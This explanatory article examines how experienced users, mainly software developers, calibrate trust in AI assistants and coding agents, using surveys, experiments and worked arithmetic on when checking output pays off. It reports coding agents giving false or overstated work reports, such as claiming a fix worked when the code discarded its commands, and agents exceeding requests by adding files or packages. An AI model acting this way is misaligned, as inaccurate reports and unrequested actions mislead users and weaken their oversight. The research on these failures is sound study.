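# How experienced users learn when to trust an AI assistant, and what happens when the model changes

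## What is a trust model, and when is it well calibrated?

AI assistants are programs built on large language models that answer questions, write text and code, and increasingly carry out whole tasks. Their mistakes cluster by type of task. An assistant can be nearly flawless at one kind of task and wrong a third of the time at another that looks no harder. People who use an assistant every day develop a sense of which tasks it tends to get wrong, and they use it to decide what to accept without checking. Human-factors researchers have studied similar decisions by pilots and plant operators for decades, but most of the recent evidence comes from software developers.

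A coding agent is an assistant that reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps. A developer who has worked with one for a year might accept a set of tests it wrote (short programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the right answer) without reading them. Later that day, when the same agent, running the same model, writes a database migration, a script that changes the structure of a live database, she might read every line before she lets it run.

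Many developers make roughly the same distinction. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) surveyed experienced developers and observed 13 of them at work. Nineteen respondents called agents suitable for writing tests, and two called them unsuitable. None called them suitable for high-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks, while eight called them unsuitable.

Someone watching her screen could not tell why she is cautious about the migration, though. She may think the agent is worse at migrations than at tests, or she may think it is equally good at both but read the migration anyway because a bad one can destroy customer data.

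### Trust and reliance

The usual distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on industrial automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. For AI assistants, trust is a user's willingness to depend on the output when a mistake would have consequences. Reliance is what the user then does, such as merging AI-written tests without reading them.

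Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as an action, linked by a chain they take from social psychology. Experience and information give a person beliefs, the beliefs feed an attitude, the attitude leads to an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances permit. Circumstances often prevent the action. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on something they don't trust much, as when a developer with a release due at six accepts a change she has real doubts about.

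Overtrust means expecting a system to be more reliable than it is on the task at hand, and undertrust means expecting it to be less reliable. The older literature has examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

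In *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed 127 studies and sorted the evidence into three layers of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general inclination to trust machines. Situational trust depends on the current circumstances, such as the stakes. Learned trust comes from what the person knows about the particular system, at first from its reputation and later from using it. They also point out that conditions in the environment affect how closely reliance follows trust, so the same level of trust can lead to different behaviour in different workplaces.

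Learned trust is the layer of trust that a user builds up over a year of daily use. Drawing on research on trust between people, Lee and See expect that a person's general inclination to trust matters most in ambiguous situations and matters less as a relationship goes on.

### The trust model

The developer's trust model is the set of beliefs she has formed from experience about how reliable the agent is on each kind of task and in each setting, which makes it more detailed than an attitude.

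*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) defines the user's mental model as a function m: x → {T, F}, which is true for an input x if the user trusts the AI to get it right and false if not. This function should match the AI's error boundary, which separates the inputs the AI gets right from those it gets wrong. In the paper's experiments, players sorted boxes with the help of an AI named Marvin. In one version of the game, Marvin was wrong about every box that was both blue and square, and a player who had worked that out had a perfect trust model.

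A real assistant's language model can succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next, so we have to replace "true" and "false" with probabilities, and the boundary between success and failure is gradual. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* that some researchers doubt for this reason whether models of trust built for earlier technology apply to generative tools. The vocabulary still seems to work, at least if "reliable" always refers to how often the assistant is right on a particular kind of task.

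A trust model is also situated, meaning it concerns one user's own tasks, code and tools. Survey respondents in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* rated agents poor at big tasks by seven to one. Yet one developer observed in the study had used an agent to move an application to React, a common library for building web interfaces, in three days instead of an estimated two weeks, and knew of no bugs since. The researchers guess that this worked because React is common and earlier code gave the agent a scaffold. If they are right, a narrower belief about well-known libraries and well-prepared code would serve that developer better than "agents are bad at big changes".

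General rankings of tasks explain very little of how much autonomy developers give a coding agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents, who rated how much autonomy they gave the agent in 11 development activities, on a scale from close supervision to independent work. Testing ranked highest, with 53% granting high autonomy, but 12% supervised the agent closely even there. Average differences between activities accounted for 2.1% of the variation in the ratings, and differences between developers for 27.6%. The remaining 70.3% would include each developer's own pattern of trusting the agent with some activities and not others, but it also includes measurement error, and the survey can't separate the two. Autonomy also isn't quite the same as trust, because a developer may hold back for reasons unrelated to the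 agent. Still, the 2.1% suggests that a general list of safe tasks would not help new users much.

Experience with the tool is different from expertise in the domain. The developer in the example knows her agent well but may not know much about databases. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows why a job title isn't enough to establish expertise. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a model rate users' expertise at the task in about 400,000 sessions with its agent Claude Code. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner, while an accountant who has never written Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. Sessions rated novice ended in success with hard evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for sessions rated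 intermediate or higher. Models judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the size of that gap is somewhat uncertain. The distinction is still sound, and the arithmetic below uses it.

### What the user has to judge

How much a trust model must cover depends on the kind of assistant. A completion tool suggests a few lines at the cursor, and the user judges them before accepting them. A chat assistant gives a longer answer with an explanation, so the user must also judge the explanation and decide which parts to use.

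With an agent, the user faces changes across many files and also the actions the agent takes along the way. A command can delete data and a file read can expose a password, and the finished code may show no trace of either. Judging code carefully does not seem to make people judge actions carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who closely reviewed most or all generated code still often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

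The agent also reports on its own work, and the report can be wrong even when the agent did change the code. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose server complained of missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said they would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's code discarded every database command it was supposed to run. Of 435 work reports that Yang and colleagues sampled from real sessions, 37% contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. So a developer can judge correctly how well an agent writes migrations and still be misled when it wrongly reports that one is finished.

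### Calibration, discrimination and the cost of checking

A good trust model needs both calibration and discrimination, which are easily confused. Calibration is how closely the user's estimate of the assistant's reliability matches its actual reliability. Discrimination is how well the user can tell the cases the assistant gets right from those it gets wrong. Lee and See describe similar qualities as calibration, resolution (how finely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability) and specificity. Trust has high functional specificity when it reflects the capabilities of particular functions rather than the system as a whole, and high temporal specificity when it reflects moment-to-moment changes in capability.

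In a hypothetical case, a user gives an assistant 100 tasks. The assistant is 98% reliable on the 50 tasks of kind A and 60% reliable on the 50 of kind B. Checking a result takes 5 minutes and catches every error. A missed error takes up 40 more minutes than one caught immediately.

If a missed error wastes 40 minutes and the assistant's reliability on a task is r, leaving a result unchecked wastes (1 − r) × 40 minutes on average. A check that takes 5 minutes is worth making when that average is more than 5, so when r is below 87.5%. In general, if a check takes time c and a missed error wastes time L, the check is worth making when r is below 1 − c/L.

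On average the assistant makes one error among the A tasks and 20 among the B tasks, which gives these totals:

| What the user checks | Minutes spent checking | Minutes lost to missed errors | Total | Results accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 500 | 0 | 500 | 79% |
| Nothing | 0 | 840 | 840 | 100% |
| Only B | 250 | 40 | 290 | 80% |
| Only A | 250 | 800 | 1,050 | 99% |
| Only the 21 faulty results | 105 | 0 | 105 | 79% |

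Suppose the user knows only that the assistant is right 79% of the time overall. That belief is perfectly calibrated, but because 79% is below 87.5%, the user checks every task and spends 500 minutes. A user who can tell A from B spends 290 minutes. Both users have the same belief about the assistant's average accuracy, so the 210 minutes saved come entirely from discrimination. No user could achieve the result in the bottom row, but it shows how much room for improvement remains for a user who notices what the failures within B have in common. A user who mistakes A for B and B for A does worse than one who never checks.

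Calibration also matters, but only when an error moves an estimate across the threshold. A user who puts A at 90% and B at 75% is wrong about both but still checks the right half. With the times assumed here, a user who undertrusts A, putting it at 85%, checks everything and wastes 210 minutes, while one who overtrusts B, putting it at 90%, checks nothing and wastes 550.

Bansal and colleagues built the same logic into the payoffs of their game. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, and working out the answer without Marvin earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time at the start, so always accepting came to zero on average and so did never accepting. Players could only make money by learning when to trust it. (What they learned could then cost them money if an update moved the errors.)

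The rule could also explain why the developer in the opening case reads the agent's migration but not its tests, even if she believes it is equally reliable at both. Suppose she correctly believes that it is 95% reliable at each. Reading a test takes 5 minutes and a missed fault in one wastes 40, so skipping the check would lose her 2 minutes on average, and she is right to skip it. Reading the migration takes 30 minutes, but a missed fault there wastes two working days, or 960 minutes. Skipping that check would lose her 48 minutes on average, so she is right to read it.

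Anthropic (2025) reports a survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, with 53 follow-up interviews. People said they tended to delegate work that was easy to verify or whose quality mattered little, which fits fairly well with weighing the effort of checking against the consequences of a mistake. One praised the assistant for "everything where validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort". Delegating a task doesn't have to mean leaving the result unchecked. When a result is easy to check, the task is safer to delegate, but the user also has a reason to check it. More than half of those surveyed said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

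The example generously assumes that checks catch every error. If a check finds only half the errors, the threshold drops from 87.5% to 75%, because the same checking time prevents half as many errors. Checking B is still worthwhile, but the total rises from 290 minutes to 690. Users learn where to check from experience with the tool, but how many errors they find there depends on their knowledge of the subject.

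The other assumption is that whoever skips the check bears the consequences of the error. Baltes and colleagues point out that in software the damage often appears later and affects someone else, such as a reviewer, a security team or the customers. If the developer loses only 10 of the 40 minutes herself, her own threshold is 50%, and she has no selfish reason to check even the B tasks. Even if she knows that the assistant gets 40% of them wrong, she leaves them unchecked, and she and her colleagues together lose 840 minutes.

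### Why acceptance rates measure neither

Companies that sell coding assistants can easily record how often users accept a suggestion, and some research treats that figure as a measure of trust. Baltes and colleagues criticise this practice. Among 58 recent papers in leading software engineering venues that mentioned trust in the title or abstract, they found three that defined it and one that drew on an established model of trust. They argue that acceptance is a behaviour that depends on time pressure, the task and the likely consequences as well as on trust. Even if acceptance did measure trust, it would not show whether the trust was deserved.

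In the last column of the table, the user who checks everything accepts 79% of results unchanged, and the user who checks only B accepts 80%. Nobody could tell from a usage log which user was which, though one spends 210 minutes more than the other. The imaginary user who goes straight to the faulty results also accepts 79%, in about a fifth of the first user's time. The 79% matches the assistant's true reliability because of the checking, so it isn't evidence of good calibration. A user who had no idea how reliable the assistant was would accept the same share by checking every result.

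Baltes and colleagues allow that acceptance rates can serve as a rough proxy when a researcher compares, say, two ways of presenting suggestions, and that seeing their own rate can help developers adjust their expectations. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) used questionnaires and written answers instead, partly because acceptance is a behaviour and partly because programmers in an earlier study preferred to get code through a chat window, where acceptance is harder to calculate than for a suggestion offered at the cursor. To measure calibration, a researcher has to ask users how reliable they expect the assistant to be on each kind of task and then find out how often it was right, since a log of accepted suggestions contains neither figure.

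## How does a user learn where an assistant fails?

A developer's first estimate of how well her agent writes database migrations is close to a guess. She expects it to get about nine in ten right, perhaps because she has heard it is good with databases or has watched it do well at something else. When the agent writes a migration, she runs it on a copy of the database and finds that every row survived or that a column is missing. She then raises or lowers her estimate a little before the next migration.

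A user therefore learns in a loop. She forms an expectation, gets an output, checks it, and uses the feedback to revise her expectation. The loop breaks most obviously when she skips the check. She then doesn't learn whether the output was right, although the task will probably feel like a success because she saw nothing go wrong.

Feedback can also arrive too late to help much. Suppose the migration removes an index, a structure that lets the database find records quickly, and the site becomes slow five weeks later when the table has grown. By then a dozen other changes have gone in, some of them her colleagues', and she may never connect the slowness with the agent. Even if she does, she has counted that migration as a success for five weeks and may have trusted others because of it.

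She also chooses, without quite meaning to, which tasks she learns about. If she reads the agent's migrations but skips its tests, her estimate gets more accurate only for migrations. Checking can weaken with long use, so more of her estimates may stop updating. The same happens with work she doesn't hand over. If she gave up on the agent's page layouts in March, she can't tell that they were fine by October.

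### Learning with and without feedback

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much undergraduates could learn from an assistant's answers alone, when nobody told them which ones were right. In the third experiment, about half of the 420 students discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. In the fifth, it always argued against a correct answer that the student had given with great confidence.

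Some students saw the correct answer after each conversation. Of these, 67% gave in to the chatbot with the good record and 21% to the one with the bad record. Among students who got no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance, so four wrong answers in a row had no measurable effect on whether they followed the fifth.

The students relied heavily on the chatbot from the first conversation, and their reliance fell only when feedback exposed errors, so in this setting feedback mostly reduced trust. Even so, in the first experiment, 61% of those who had just seen the chatbot be wrong four times still followed it on the last question, which they felt unsure about.

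Knowing the subject can partly replace feedback. In the opening conversation, which was about a question the student felt sure of, students sided with the chatbot in 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On questions they felt unsure of, they were no more likely to side with it when it was right. This is a small example of the advantage domain experts have, although students still gave up a correct answer in more than half of the disagreements where the chatbot was wrong.

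Five conversations are very few, and a chatbot instructed to persuade is not an ordinary assistant. Developers can also check an assistant's code by running it. But Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask assistants about things they don't already know, where they are least able to notice mistakes.

### Two conditions for reliable intuition

An experienced user often just feels that an output needs a second look. Psychologists have long asked whether such feelings deserve any weight, and Gary Klein and Daniel Kahneman had spent their careers on opposite sides of the question. Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, and Kahneman studied professionals whose confident judgements were wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that intuition becomes reliable when the environment is regular enough to offer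 valid cues and the person has an adequate opportunity to learn them, through long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. Fire commanders and neonatal nurses meet both conditions fairly well. People who pick individual stocks don't, because any public cue to a stock's future is already in its price.

Daily use of an assistant partly meets the first condition. The assistant's mistakes cluster, and a user can often see the relevant cues, such as how common a library is or how large a change she has asked for. She can learn from these cues even if the same request succeeds on Monday and fails on Tuesday. Kahneman and Klein count poker as a regular environment because a good player's bets pay off on average, even though many of them lose. Similarly, a user can learn that an assistant fails at 40% of one recognisable kind of task. Learning is harder when two tasks look alike to her and the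 assistant can handle only one of them, or when a new model replaces the old one and the cues suddenly change.

The second condition depends on the task. Users notice within seconds when code doesn't run. A security hole may go unnoticed for a year, and if code is merely awkward to maintain, nobody may ever blame the assistant. Feedback is often even poorer outside programming. Someone who follows an assistant's advice on a job application and doesn't get the job learns very little about whether the advice was good.

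A user may have a reliable sense of some failures and a poor sense of others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors, for instance, can be expert with accounts receivable but do much less well with signs of fraud. Similarly, a developer could be very good at guessing whether her agent's code will run but bad at guessing whether it is secure. She would not feel the difference, because people can't reliably tell their skilled intuitions from their unskilled ones by how confident they feel.

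Misleading feedback is more dangerous than missing feedback. Kahneman and Klein borrow the example of an early twentieth-century physician who tested his hunches about which patients would develop typhoid by feeling their tongues. He didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave them the disease and his hunches kept coming true. A developer who relies on an agent's own reports for feedback on its work has a milder version of this problem. Yang and colleagues found that many such reports are false or overstated in places, so if she takes them at face value, she will repeatedly see her trust confirmed.

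### Which failures people can learn

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used the box-sorting game with the AI named Marvin to find out which patterns of error people can learn. They hired 25 online workers for each pattern. The conditions for learning were nearly ideal, since players got feedback after every decision and had nothing else to attend to.

Players scored higher when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell when the boxes had more visible features, because players had more possible failure patterns to rule out.

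Consistency mattered too. The researchers compared four versions of the game:

| Marvin's error rate on boxes that fit the pattern | Error rate on all other boxes | Share of players choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | rose to 100% |
| 85% | 0% | rose to 100% |
| 70% | 0% | rose to 100% |
| 85% | 15% | stayed near 50% |

People could cope when an assistant failed only some of the time in its weak area, though they learned that area less easily, but not when it also made errors where it was supposed to be reliable. This is a problem for users of language models, which can make errors almost anywhere.

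The payoffs may explain some of the failure in the last row. Players gained 4 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. When Marvin was always right outside the pattern, accepting his answer there earned 4 cents every time. When he was wrong there 15% of the time, it earned 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so a player who gave up on Marvin altogether lost almost nothing and had little reason to keep learning. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam. This may have removed some honest players who never worked out the pattern, so the results are best read as describing people who learned reasonably well.

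One player learned unevenly even in the easiest version of the game. The assistant, Marvin, was weak on small circles. She learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned those separately. She made another mistake on a small red circle before she began treating all small circles alike. This took about 45 rounds, even though feedback was instant and she had only three features to consider.

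A coding task has no fixed list of features that might affect whether an assistant fails. The language, the age of the code, the size of the change and the wording of the request might all matter, or none might. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) treats the user's problem mathematically, as learning a map of where a model is reliable. It shows that even a sophisticated learner makes slow progress when tasks vary along many dimensions or when reliability changes abruptly between neighbouring tasks. Users of a real system seem to have had this trouble. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people worked with an assistant that looked for stalled blood vessels in videos. After several stages of work, 72% either were unsure what types of errors it made or said they didn't know.

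In July 2026, the abstract of *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) noted that little research had compared different patterns of AI error, so much of the evidence on how users learn where an assistant fails comes from a game about boxes.

### How slowly evidence accumulates

Even a user who checks everything and knows exactly which kinds of task to distinguish has to wait for enough cases of each kind to judge how often the assistant fails. If the assistant fails at a rate p on one kind of task, and the failures are independent, the chance of n results in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a run, the user can rule out, at 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. The highest rate not ruled out is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n for long runs.

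Ten clean results in a row rule out only a failure rate above about 26%, while sixty rule out a rate above about 5%. An assistant that fails one time in five would still complete ten tasks without a failure about once in nine tries, though many people would call it thoroughly proven after such a run.

The amount of evidence she needs depends on which task she wants to stop checking. For tests, we assumed earlier that a check takes 5 minutes and a missed fault loses 40, so skipping the check saves time on average if the agent fails less than 12.5% of the time. Establishing that at 95% confidence takes 23 results in a row without a fault. For migrations, where a check takes 30 minutes and a missed fault loses 960, the failure rate has to be below about 3.1%, which takes 95 results in a row to establish. At one migration a week she would need nearly two years, and the model behind the agent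 would probably have changed by then.

The 95% standard is arguably too strict for someone who only wants to save time on average. If she starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely, her best estimate after n clean results is 1/(n + 2). That falls below the threshold for tests after 7 clean results and below the threshold for migrations after 31. She needs fewer results this way, but 31 migrations is still a lot. Only results she has checked count, and the calculation assumes that her checks catch every fault. If they catch only half, sixty clean checks rule out a true failure rate above about 10%, rather than 5%.

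Distinguishing more kinds of task also requires more checked results. A developer who sorts her work into ten kinds of task needs 600 checked results to have sixty of each. If she lumps them together, she reaches sixty quickly, but the resulting average may describe none of the ten. In practice, people generalize from a handful of cases to tasks that seem similar, rather than waiting for 600 results.

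### Generalising from a few cases

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use the term "human generalisation function" for how people judge, from a model's answer to one question, how likely it is to answer another correctly. To measure it, they asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and then asked about the first question again. They collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

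For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds, but the changes that did occur were fairly predictable. The researchers trained a small language model on the responses, and it ranked a pair that changed someone's belief above a pair that didn't about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

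Part of that asymmetry is statistically justified, because when an assistant is usually right, a failure carries more information than another success. By the formula above, a user who has seen ten successes and no failures would estimate the failure rate at about 8%. Another success barely changes that estimate, while a failure nearly doubles it to 15%.

People generalise from an assistant's answers in predictable ways, but their conclusions can still be wrong. People who saw the model Llama-2 70B correctly work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, but it then got the arithmetic wrong. It also tracked footballers swapping positions in one puzzle but failed another with almost the same wording. A person's success at the first task in each pair would be excellent evidence that they could do the second.

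Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models by how well their successes and failures matched what people would expect. GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) when users were assumed to act on any answer they thought more than 50% likely to be right, but lowest (0.379) when they were assumed to act only above 99%. Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392 at the 99% threshold. They suggest this is because larger models can induce false confidence. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca is small, though, and the expectations came from a model trained to imitate survey respondents who had each seen a single answer. The eight models are also long out of date, but people probably still expect related skills to go together.

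*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted other humans' choices substantially more accurately than an AI's. Both findings would make sense if people base their expectations of AI on what they know about each other.

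If so, a mistake on an easy task should be especially damaging, since a person who fails at something easy will usually fail at something hard. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and saw it fail at one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents each time it produced the right diagram.

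Bids fell as errors rose, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. They were slightly lower when the tool had failed on easy diagrams (23 cents) than on hard ones (25 cents), but the difference was not statistically significant. Raux and Dreyfuss had earlier found that people lower their estimates more after a failure on an easy task, so the question is open. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an odd pattern of errors as long as they can see the pattern clearly.

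The bids also changed less than the observed success rate did. Someone who took that rate at face value and cared only about expected winnings would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted themselves as well as the tool, which could explain why they bid so low after one error. Self-doubt explains less well why five errors in ten lowered bids by only 6 cents.

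### The first days with an assistant

New users have seen the fewest cases, but they still form a view quickly, as *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* shows. The study followed 71 students through their first serious use of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that about half of them had never used. The students first attended an 80-minute class in which the instructor explained how language models work, demonstrated Copilot getting things right and wrong, and set a short exercise. They then spent ten days using Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

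After the class, 49% said their trust had risen and 17% said it had fallen. After the project, 39% reported a rise and 37% a fall. More than a third now said that Copilot needs a competent programmer, typically because they had to find the right file or fix a bug themselves.

The students' agreement with the statement "I know what will happen the next time I use GitHub Copilot" rose from 2.59 to 3.58 on a five-point scale during the class, before they had used the tool much, and then only to 3.83 over the ten days. They may have learned something real from the explanation, but the researchers didn't test whether they could predict Copilot's behaviour any better. An hour is long enough for people to feel they understand a tool without learning much about it. That would matter a good deal if people's habits with an assistant settle early, as chat logs suggest.

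Students with the same tool and the same assignment drew opposite conclusions. Of those whose trust rose during the project, 57% mentioned correct code, and of those whose trust fell, 54% mentioned incorrect code. They may have prompted the tool differently or noticed different things. But chance alone could explain some of the difference. If an assistant fails at a fifth of all subtasks and each student tries ten, about one student in nine will see no failures and about one in three will see three or more.

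The study covered only ten days and students in one advanced course at the University of California San Diego, and it had no comparison group. A professional working on her own code may well judge Copilot differently.

### What users learn from other people

Users who have too few cases of their own can draw on other people's. Twenty colleagues who have each checked three clean migrations have sixty between them, which would take one developer more than a year to collect at one a week. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* summarises research by Cheng and colleagues on how online communities shape trust in coding assistants. Developers in these communities valued clear demonstrations and accounts of how a tool had performed on realistic jobs with "lots of files" and "lots of context". They also found explanations there of how the tools produce their output.

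Pooled experience is a reliable guide only if the cases are similar and people report all outcomes equally often. A colleague's three migrations may have run on a smaller database, or with last spring's model. People are also more likely to post about a deleted production database, or a whole application built in an afternoon, than about a routine migration that went well. A user who reads many such posts will know what an assistant can do at its best and worst, but may have little idea how often it does either.

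Published test scores are another kind of second-hand evidence. They don't rely on stories, but they can overstate how reliable a model is in use. Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose pylons are what the model knows. The planks between them are safe when the gap is short and dangerous when it is long. If half the gaps are 2 metres and half are 8, the average gap is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 80% of the distance on the long planks, so the average gap she experiences, weighted by distance, is 6.8 metres. A benchmark that counts each gap once reflects the 5-metre average, not the 6.8 metres that users experience. Sampling tasks in proportion to how often users meet them would avoid this problem, but the score would still be only an average.

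Experienced colleagues may know more useful things than they can easily pass on. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first explain how, but when researchers took them through particular cases, they found a range of cues. Some had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. The researchers checked the cues with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a training programme. A developer who wants to learn from a colleague's year with an agent might likewise do better to ask about particular cases than to ask which tasks are safe. "Don't trust it with migrations" is hard to apply to a different database, but if the colleague describes the last three migrations that went wrong and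 what first looked odd about them, the developer can look for similar signs in her own.

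## What do experienced users know, and how do they supervise an assistant?

A developer who asks her colleagues what a year with an agent has taught them will mostly hear about tasks: it is good at this, and she should keep it away from that. Huang, Reyna and colleagues gathered answers of this kind for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. Besides observing 13 developers at work, they surveyed 99 with at least three years of professional experience and counted how many described each task as suitable or unsuitable for an agent. These are some of the counts:

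| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Tedious or repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Writing documentation | 20 | 0 |
| Refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) | 18 | 3 |
| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 |
| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
| Fitting new code into existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
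| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business logic and work that needs domain knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Producing code that needs no changes or checks | 5 | 23 |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 |

The counts cover only respondents who happened to mention a task. For example, nobody called documentation unsuitable, but 79 respondents didn't mention it. The researchers also recruited through AI-related code repositories, and only 6% of the people they contacted replied. The sample therefore leans towards enthusiasts, which if anything makes the complaints more believable.

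The table mixes beliefs about how well agents work with beliefs about how they should be used. Respondents who warned against using agents on old code were describing the agent's mistakes. One complained that it "often wrote custom code for pre-existing functions in core libraries". Many of those who said that agents shouldn't replace human decisions were talking about who ought to be responsible, and a more reliable agent might not change their minds. People sometimes mix the two when they describe what an agent is "good for".

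Many of the beliefs are also conditional. Respondents liked using agents to carry out a clear plan, but all seven who mentioned vague or open-ended requests said agents were unsuitable for such requests. One found an agent very effective at fixing a bug when they could point it to a specific failing test. Respondents disagreed about using agents for planning, partly because they meant different things by it. Some who used agents for planning wanted a partner to argue with, and one observed developer asked the agent to challenge his proposals.

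Experienced users also know the early signs of trouble. Eight of the 13 observed developers said that agents sometimes do more than they were asked to, such as creating extra files, rewriting whole sections or installing unneeded packages. A survey respondent warned of agents getting stuck in loops while debugging. Knowing these signs helps a user stop a job that she was right to delegate but that has started to go wrong.

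### How long the list stays true

Huang and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2025, and ten of the 13 developers they observed used Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-5. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt, 2026) credits that model with a jump in reliability that helped coding agents become mainstream. The table therefore records what developers believed about coding agents just before a large change in them. One respondent had already noticed that newer models could handle bigger tasks than those of a few months earlier.

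Later evidence suggests that some of these beliefs are more outdated than others. In Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Huang and colleagues' respondents had called deployment work unsuitable by eight to three. People had evidently become more willing to let an agent try such work, though it may still have done it badly.

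Developers were still wary of using AI on live systems a year later. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a large annual survey of developers. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those developing with AI used it to generate code in areas they knew and 61% to debug, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems. Ververs and colleagues compared the writings of four prominent early adopters from 2025 with a survey of developers in 2026. They found that agents were much more involved by 2026, but still in supporting roles, with humans accountable for the result. They describe their study as exploratory and don't generalise from it statistically, but it agrees with the other evidence that developers gave agents more work without handing over responsibility.

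### How developers plan and check

Huang and colleagues watched 13 developers work with an agent. Eleven were doing more than debugging, and all eleven kept control of the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised a plan the agent had drafted, and one wrote his own and had the agent polish it. Two of the plans had more than 70 steps, but neither developer ever let the agent carry out more than six at once. The median across all 13 developers was 1.8 steps per prompt.

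Working in small batches makes sense even with a good agent. If the agent gets each step right 95% of the time and the failures are independent, a 70-step plan carried out in one go has a 97% chance of containing at least one mistake, while a batch of two steps has about a 10% chance. Working in batches doesn't prevent these mistakes, but the developer finds each one before other work builds on it. She also has a much better idea of which request caused it, so she learns more from the feedback.

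The developers checked the agent's work differently depending on whether they knew the subject. All nine who were working in their own domain carefully reviewed every change the agent made. Four others were working in unfamiliar domains, and three of them let the agent lead the implementation without necessarily reading its code. They still watched the agent's decisions and tested what the program did, and two of the three refused to let the agent install additional packages. The fourth wrote the code himself and used the agent to explain a system he didn't know.

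Observations of thirteen people doing thirteen different tasks can't establish a general rule, but we'd expect this difference. A developer working outside her domain can still see whether a page loads or a button works, and she can learn how often the agent gets such things wrong. She learns much less about faults that only show in the code, such as a missing database index. Most of Huang and colleagues' participants seem to have understood this, since 11 of the 13 observed developers and 65 of the 99 respondents said that their own expertise was critical to using agents well.

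### Did trust triple in 2026?

Stack Overflow (2026) asked 14,304 developers how much they trusted the output of AI tools or agents in their work, and gave them these options:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
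| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or no use of AI tools | 0.5% |

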